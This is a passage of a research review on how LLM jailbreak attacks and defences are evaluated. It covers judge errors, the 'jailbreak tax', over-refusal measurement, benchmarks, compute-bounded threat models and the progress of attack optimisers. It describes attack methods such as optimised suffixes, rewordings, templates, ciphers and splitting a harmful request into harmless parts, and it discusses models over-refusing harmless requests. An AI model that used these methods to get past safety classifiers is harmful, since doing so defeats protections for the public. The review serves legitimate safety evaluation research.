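Rando and colleagues describe a further problem that arises when a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge. Suppose a judge misses 15% of harmful answers, and the defence uses the same model as its filter. The filter blocks everything the judge would have flagged, so the measured attack success rate is zero, but the 15% it misses still reaches the attacker. A judge built differently from the filter, with some human checks, reduces this risk. Maple and colleagues don't test any model that is part of their judge.

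### When a jailbroken answer is a worse answer

A rubric can check whether an answer is convincing, but a convincing answer may still be wrong. To measure correctness without using dangerous questions, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If $U_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $U_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, then

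$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_0-U_J}{U_0}$$

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The rewording attack had a tax of 91% on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B. Since the original model got 93.9% of these problems right, only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Simply telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse had no tax, so the refusals had not damaged the model's ability.

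An attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% when the questions mentioned harmful subjects. Souly and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to lower the quality of answers from a model with no safety training.

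Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken than smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by Anthropic, suggests that more capable models lose less. It tested Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of scientific questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning allowed, lost 7.7%. Many of these jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode, and this may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

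The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning: 21.8% across all models on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test on a longer task, the average loss was 40%. But with the strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, the loss for Opus 4.6 was only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This seems right, particularly as Anthropic has since released stronger models.

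### What ordinary users lose

The tests of usefulness are also incomplete. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with reference answers, so its score can show that quality has generally declined, but not why. If a defence made Vicuna refuse 5% of instructions at random, and every refusal lost the comparison, its score would fall from 54.4% to 51.7%. Slightly worse answers to every instruction could produce the same fall. Most of the instructions are ordinary, so a defence that refuses only sensitive questions would hardly change the score.

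Over-refusal benchmarks test whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They can expose a model that reacts to alarming words, but they are a poor guide to how often users would meet the problem, because real users rarely ask such questions. Developers can also train a model on well-known examples without improving how it handles new ones.

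These tests may miss refusals triggered by the form of a request. The R2D2 model, for instance, refused harmless requests phrased as short commands. In the MLCommons tests, three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. Putting harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks would help check this.

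Refusal rates on real traffic measure how often a defence interrupts users, but the average can hide a serious loss for a small group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a biologist and a classifier blocks half of those requests and no others. The overall refusal rate is then 0.05%, the same as the rate Anthropic measured for its newest classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the service would be nearly useless to biologists. Once people learn what the system refuses, some also stop asking and disappear from the data. Someone also has to read a sample of the refused requests to separate false alarms from real attacks.

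Some studies of defences hardly measure lost usefulness. Niloy and Rahaman tested three of their four defences on only ten harmless prompts. Even if a defence blocked none of the ten, it could plausibly block a quarter of all harmless requests. Their most effective defence, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, cut the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 50% to 10%, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it caused the model to refuse.

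### HarmBench and JailbreakBench in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to make results comparable. HarmBench supplied 510 harmful behaviours, a trained classifier to judge the answers, and results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. Mazeika and colleagues designed it to cover many kinds of harm, allow fair comparisons and resist scoring errors. Some of its requests come with background material, and others involve images or copyrighted text, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). JailbreakBench focused on reproducibility, with a fixed set of behaviours, standard assumptions about the attacker, shared test settings and published attack prompts.

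Researchers still use both, but they disagree about what standard tests should measure. Schwinn and colleagues object to HarmBench's copyright tests because some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text. A model that reproduces such text on request may be working as designed, yet HarmBench counts this as a lack of robustness.

Public prompts have also had two years to enter training data. Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks on HarmBench and on a new set of requests. Against Claude 3.7, one multi-turn attack succeeded 26.5% of the time on HarmBench and 50% on the new requests, while the rewording attack's success rate rose from 12% to 32%. These increases would be consistent with the model having learned the old prompts. But another attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18%, and some older models also did worse on the new requests, so the two sets may simply differ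 in difficulty.

MLCommons responds to this risk by keeping its attack prompts and the details of its judge private. The first complete version of its test, from October 2026, scores eight open models on 264 requests covering 11 kinds of harm, with and without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the results. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the evidence, but this only partly replaces the open checking that JailbreakBench was designed for.

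### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues proposed in 2025 that more research should avoid judging harm. A benchmark could test whether attacks can make a model use particular slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harmfulness. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful input exists, and could measure how close each attack gets to finding it. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend open models and shared leaderboards, so that others can repeat the tests.

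These tests would make it easier to compare search methods. If an attack fails to extract a key that some input is known to release, the search is clearly at fault. An attack on an ordinary chatbot might instead fail because no input would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* has a similar advantage because it uses mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can check.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple objectives may miss real harm. Image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes sometimes failed when an attacker changed the colours instead. People discovered ways past language models' refusals that automated attacks had not revealed, such as putting a request in the past tense or asking politely. Tests on a single model also leave out the input filters, output filters and account monitoring that a real attacker has to get past.

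They therefore present simple tests as a supplement to realistic ones, which seems sensible. A secret-key test can show that one attack algorithm searches better than another, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the complete system would give someone useful help with a dangerous task. To find that out, it still needs realistic requests and people qualified to check the answers.

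## Why defending language models differs from defending image classifiers

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows which way to change each one. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so automated attacks on language models take far more computation. This helped make the simple defences of 2023 look strong. But people defending language models also lack a natural limit on what the attacker may change and a clear definition of failure, both of which image research had. Automated text search was still unreliable in 2026, but attackers broke most defences anyway, largely by using skilled people and other language models.

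### Searching pixels and searching tokens

The number of possible inputs doesn't explain why text is harder to search. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can be any of

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

strings, and the 2023 budget of 513,000 model evaluations covers almost none of them. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at the usual limit the attacker can set each one to any of about 17 levels. That allows roughly $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, altered images. The image attacker faces vastly more possibilities and still usually needs only about ten gradient steps.

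What differs is how much the gradient reveals. If the attacker changes an input $x$ by $d$, the loss becomes

$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot d$$

with an error that grows roughly with the square of the size of $d$. An image attacker can keep $d$ small, so the approximation is good, and one gradient gives a useful direction for all 3,072 values at once. Swapping one token for another is too large a jump for the approximation to be reliable, so the text search has to run the model on hundreds of candidate strings per round.

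A gradient step takes about as much computation as three ordinary model evaluations, so a ten-step image attack takes the equivalent of about 30 evaluations. The suffix search used about 17,000 times as many. Jain and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, which fits a comparison with the easiest image attacks, since these can succeed with a single gradient.

Two kinds of experiment suggest that language models are hard to attack mainly because users can send them only tokens. The first kind attacks models that also accept images. Jain and colleagues note that optimisers succeeded against these models first, because they could adjust the pixels. The second kind attacks a model's embeddings, which also allows small steps. Schwinn and Geisler succeeded against circuit breakers this way, which shows that a language model can be as fragile as an image classifier when the attacker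 is not limited to tokens.

### Why more freedom may not help a text attacker

If the limit $\epsilon$ on changes to an image is doubled, an attacker can still make every change allowed before, as well as larger ones. A gradient step takes no more computation than before, so a competent attack should do at least as well.

A longer suffix also gives a text attacker more strings to choose from, some of which may work better than any short one. But each extra token multiplies the number of strings by 32,000, while the budget stays the same. A 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token replacements, of which the 2023 search tried 512 per round. A 40-token suffix allows about 1.28 million. Each evaluation also takes more computation because the model has to process more text. Jain and colleagues conclude that a longer string is not guaranteed to help a partly random search. Their results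 fit this, since 10-token suffixes beat 20-token ones when the attack also had to keep perplexity low.

Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the picture. The attacker can then replace the whole picture and is certain to win, so if a defence still appears to work, the attack must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check fails for chatbots, because even attacks with no limit on the prompt often fail unless people put in a lot of manual work.

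### Norm bounds and compute bounds

In computer vision, the norm bound allows only small changes to an image, as a rough way of keeping its correct label the same. The bound let researchers compare methods, even though real attackers had no reason to respect it. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Unlike an altered image, an attacker's prompt has no true label to preserve, and it doesn't need to look innocent because usually nobody reads it before the model does. Jain and colleagues note that the only firm limit is the length of text the model accepts, which is usually long enough not to constrain an attacker.

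Without a limit, it is hard to say which attacks should count. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The answer contains harmful content, but the attacker has learned nothing and the test has revealed no new weakness.

Deciding what a model should train against is also hard. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared a small Qwen model with a version given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. With the extra training, the success rate of an attack that rewords requests fell from 98% to 75%, but that of the suffix attack rose from 36% to 67%. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that training against one kind of attack can leave a model more exposed to another.

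One possible substitute for the norm bound is a limit on how unusual the text may be. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes such a limit, using the lookup-table filter described earlier. Holding different attacks to the same limit makes comparisons fairer, but it rules out few successful attacks. Across ten open models, the limit reduced the average success rate of the best attack only from 89% to 82%, and that of the suffix attack from 28% to 24%.

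Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. They argued that computation is the real constraint on a text attacker, and that researchers need to limit it anyway to run the attacks. A compute limit also discourages very long suffixes without setting a maximum length, for the reasons above.

Counting model evaluations treats a small model and a large one alike, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations. Reading or writing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about

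$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. They add up the operations used by the target model, any model that helps to write the attack, and the judge. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, by the point at which half the requests had succeeded. The targets are three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | Optimised suffix | Language model rewords the request | Ready-made templates |
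|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

On the largest model, the suffix attack needed about 18 times as much computation as the templates. It succeeded on 73% of requests within ten steps, compared with 94% for the templates. A defence that only increases the computation needed for suffix searches would therefore do little to protect this model, because attackers can use the templates instead.

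Suffix attacks needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude from this that larger models are much better protected. But most of the increase reflects the computation needed to run the largest model, which has about 15 times as many parameters. Resistance also increased somewhat, as the attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

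These figures also come from a very short search. A full run of the 2023 attack takes roughly $3\times10^{17}$ operations, about 750 times the 400 trillion in the table. The search succeeded so early against the 7-billion-parameter model that the result may reflect weak refusal training as much as a good attack.

Limiting an attacker's compute has drawbacks that limiting the norm of an image perturbation doesn't. Anyone can check that an altered image is within the limit by subtracting the original, but a prompt doesn't show how much computation was used to find it. Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people can reuse it with almost no further computation. When the target is a commercial service, the company runs the model, so the attacker pays fees and risks losing the account instead of supplying the computation.

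A defence's weaknesses can also go unnoticed when attacking it takes a lot of compute. The lookup-table study avoided measuring perplexity with a language model because an attacker would then have to run that model on every candidate string. According to the study, such a defence might look robust only because testers don't have enough compute to attack it properly. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra compute should count as security, but it makes a defence harder to evaluate.

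### The case for grey-box testing

Besides the secrecy of companies' model parameters, Jain and colleagues had another reason for preferring grey-box tests. They argued that image researchers had already learned what they can from white-box tests, namely that perfect robustness is out of reach even against small changes. With language models, they thought researchers could still learn something from defences that would fail a white-box test.

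Schwinn and colleagues take the opposite view, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. The principle allows a secret key, but a model's parameters are poorly suited to that role. A key is random and easy to replace, whereas a leaked model is expensive to retrain, and models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

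How well attacks transfer between models seems to vary more for text than for images. Images that Carlini and Wagner altered to fool a copy of a classifier nearly always fooled the original too. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised jailbreak suffixes on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and these worked 15% of the time on a newer model with 8 billion. Further computation on the small model soon stopped helping. The 2023 suffixes had also transferred very unevenly to commercial models.

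The comparison slightly overstates how much secrecy protects language models, because the copied image classifier was much more like its target than the small Qwen model was. Still, hiding the parameters seems to protect a language model better than an image classifier against optimised attacks. Hiding them does much less against fluent jailbreaks. The template and rewording attacks in the table never used the target's parameters, yet they needed less computation and succeeded more often.

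Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn why a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues note that some commercial models became resistant to the 2023 suffixes soon after their publication. The companies may have made the models more robust, or they may only have added a filter for that kind of string. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their systems without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system from the first.

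### Preventing answers instead of errors

An image classifier has to label every image correctly. It should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so a defender can't solve the problem by banning the word. A guarded chatbot seems to have a simpler task, because it should never explain how to build a bomb, whoever asks and however they ask. Rando and colleagues discuss this difference as a reason some researchers give for thinking jailbreaks may be easier to stop.

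Defenders of a language model can check its answers as well as its prompts, because a harmful answer often looks harmful. An image classifier's output doesn't allow this check, since the label "guacamole" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Schwinn and colleagues, who are generally pessimistic, accept that the meaning in prompts and answers makes possible some defences that image classifiers never had. The best example is Anthropic's trained classifiers, which stopped most of the prompts that got past the model's own refusal training.

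A harmful answer doesn't always look harmful on its own, so Anthropic's later system checks it together with the question. Rando and colleagues raise the deeper problem that someone can split a harmful request into harmless ones. Suppose a task needs ten pieces of information that each have ordinary uses, and a classifier flags each question at its normal-traffic rate of 0.05%. It then has about a 0.5% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. To stop this user, the company would have to refuse questions that it wants to answer for everyone else. It could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but not across services run by other companies.

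An attacker who splits a request into separate questions has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and a novice often knows neither. A safeguard can therefore still deny a beginner complete, step-by-step help. But it can't guarantee that the model never contributes to a harmful result, because each answer may be within the rules on its own.

Requiring a chatbot never to give dangerous instructions is a much higher standard than image research uses. The best robust classifier for CIFAR-10 withstands attacks on about 74% of test images, but a chatbot that withheld dangerous instructions from only 74% of attackers would be a failure. Attackers can also choose what to try and reuse any approach that works.

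The claim that jailbreaks are easier to stop than attacks on image classifiers seems right for explicit, complete answers in a narrow field such as chemical weapons. It is weaker for hacking, where the harm in a piece of code depends on the user's intent, which the text may not reveal.

### What happened to text optimisers after 2023

Jain and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether much better text optimisers were possible. If so, they expected the security of language models to become more like that of image classifiers, where simple attacks quickly defeat complicated defences.

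The optimisers used to attack language models have improved only modestly. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) ran 14 of them on four open models, giving each up to about as much computation as one original suffix search. Two refinements of that 2023 method had the best average ranks, at about 3 and 3.5 out of 14, compared with about 4.5 for the original. A version of the leading method that used random numbers in place of the gradient had an average rank of about 5, not significantly worse than the original. The gradient clearly helps, but it matters less than in image attacks, which would lose nearly all their power if random numbers replaced it.

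Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared eight ways of strengthening these attacks on a Gemma model. A hand-written prompt template worked best, and most of the attack's success came from the template rather than the optimised string. The best attack in the lookup-table study also used a hand-written template, combined with a random search that needed no gradients.

AI agents can now improve the optimisers too. In *Claudini* (2026), methods devised by agents beat an open safety model from OpenAI up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. The new methods need full access to the model under attack, and *Claudini* does not present them as a major advance in the strength of jailbreaks.

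Better optimisers also became less necessary as language models and people proved able to find attacks. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on text unreliable in 2025 and generally recommended methods that change the wording directly. They broke most of the twelve defences they tested by using language models to propose and revise attacks, and by recruiting human attackers. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since done better than typical human testers on prompt injection, which suggests that language models will do more of the work of finding attacks.

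The success of language models as attackers depends heavily on the test. The rewording attack succeeded on 97% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, but averaged 13% in the lookup-table study, where the gradient-based suffix attack did better. The studies used different target models, and the lookup-table study gave every model a standing safety instruction. Neither study supports a general ranking of attacks, though in both, at least one other method beat the suffix attack.

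The answer to the 2023 question is therefore mixed. Determined attackers can break most published defences, as they could with images, but they have done so without a fast and reliable search algorithm. Nasr and colleagues think the problem is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts use automated tools but the best attacks depend on human ingenuity. With images, simple programs broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

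A researcher with a new image defence can run a standard attack to get a reasonable first estimate of its strength, but no equally dependable attack exists for testing chatbot defences. The lack of such an attack also makes adversarial training harder for chatbots. Attacks on embeddings and activations partly make up for this, but jailbreaks in ordinary language may exploit weaknesses that these attacks miss.

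### Whether the field is making progress

The title of a paper that Rando and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning says that research on attacks and defences for language models "is not making any progress". They argue that researchers couldn't defend image classifiers against small changes to images, and have since moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. As a result, another decade of work might achieve little. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion.

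Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views, including that the problems look worse only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They accept that showing an attack on a real system is valuable when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrower problems with exact definitions, and argue that researchers who can't solve these have little hope of solving the general one.

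Another view is that companies don't need a provably secure model if several layers of defence make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users, but they worry that the systems are too complicated and secret for outsiders to test thoroughly, and that hidden flaws could later cause serious breaches. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which itself uses layered defences.

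The most direct objection is that newer systems are harder to break. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true in general, but they distinguish typical attacks from the worst case. A company can stop most attempts while a few still work, and those few matter more as models become more capable. They also doubt that current tests can measure progress reliably.

Later evidence makes the title seem too strong. The time the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. The testers were skilled and were looking for the worst case, so the increase reflects more than better handling of casual attempts. The evidence still supports part of the argument, because the testers eventually succeeded and nobody could have calculated in advance how long they would need.

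There is also some progress on the kind of narrow problem that Rando and colleagues recommend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a model needs before a suffix attack of fixed strength succeeds at most 10% of the time. In its main test, the computation needed grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{0.6}$, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of the computation used in the model's original training, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

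This result is encouraging for defenders because it shows that larger models can reach a set level of protection with relatively few resources. But the attacker's effort stayed fixed, so it is unclear how these models would fare if that effort grew too. Howe and colleagues had earlier found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's effort, even against models with adversarial training.

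Progress also depends on outside researchers testing published defences. They broke more than 50 image defences, and the field learned which methods to distrust. Schwinn and colleagues doubted that the same would happen with language models, because the attacks take so much computation and human effort. Nasr and colleagues then broke twelve language model defences, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and hundreds of people helped with the testing. Few university groups could repeat that effort for every new defence.
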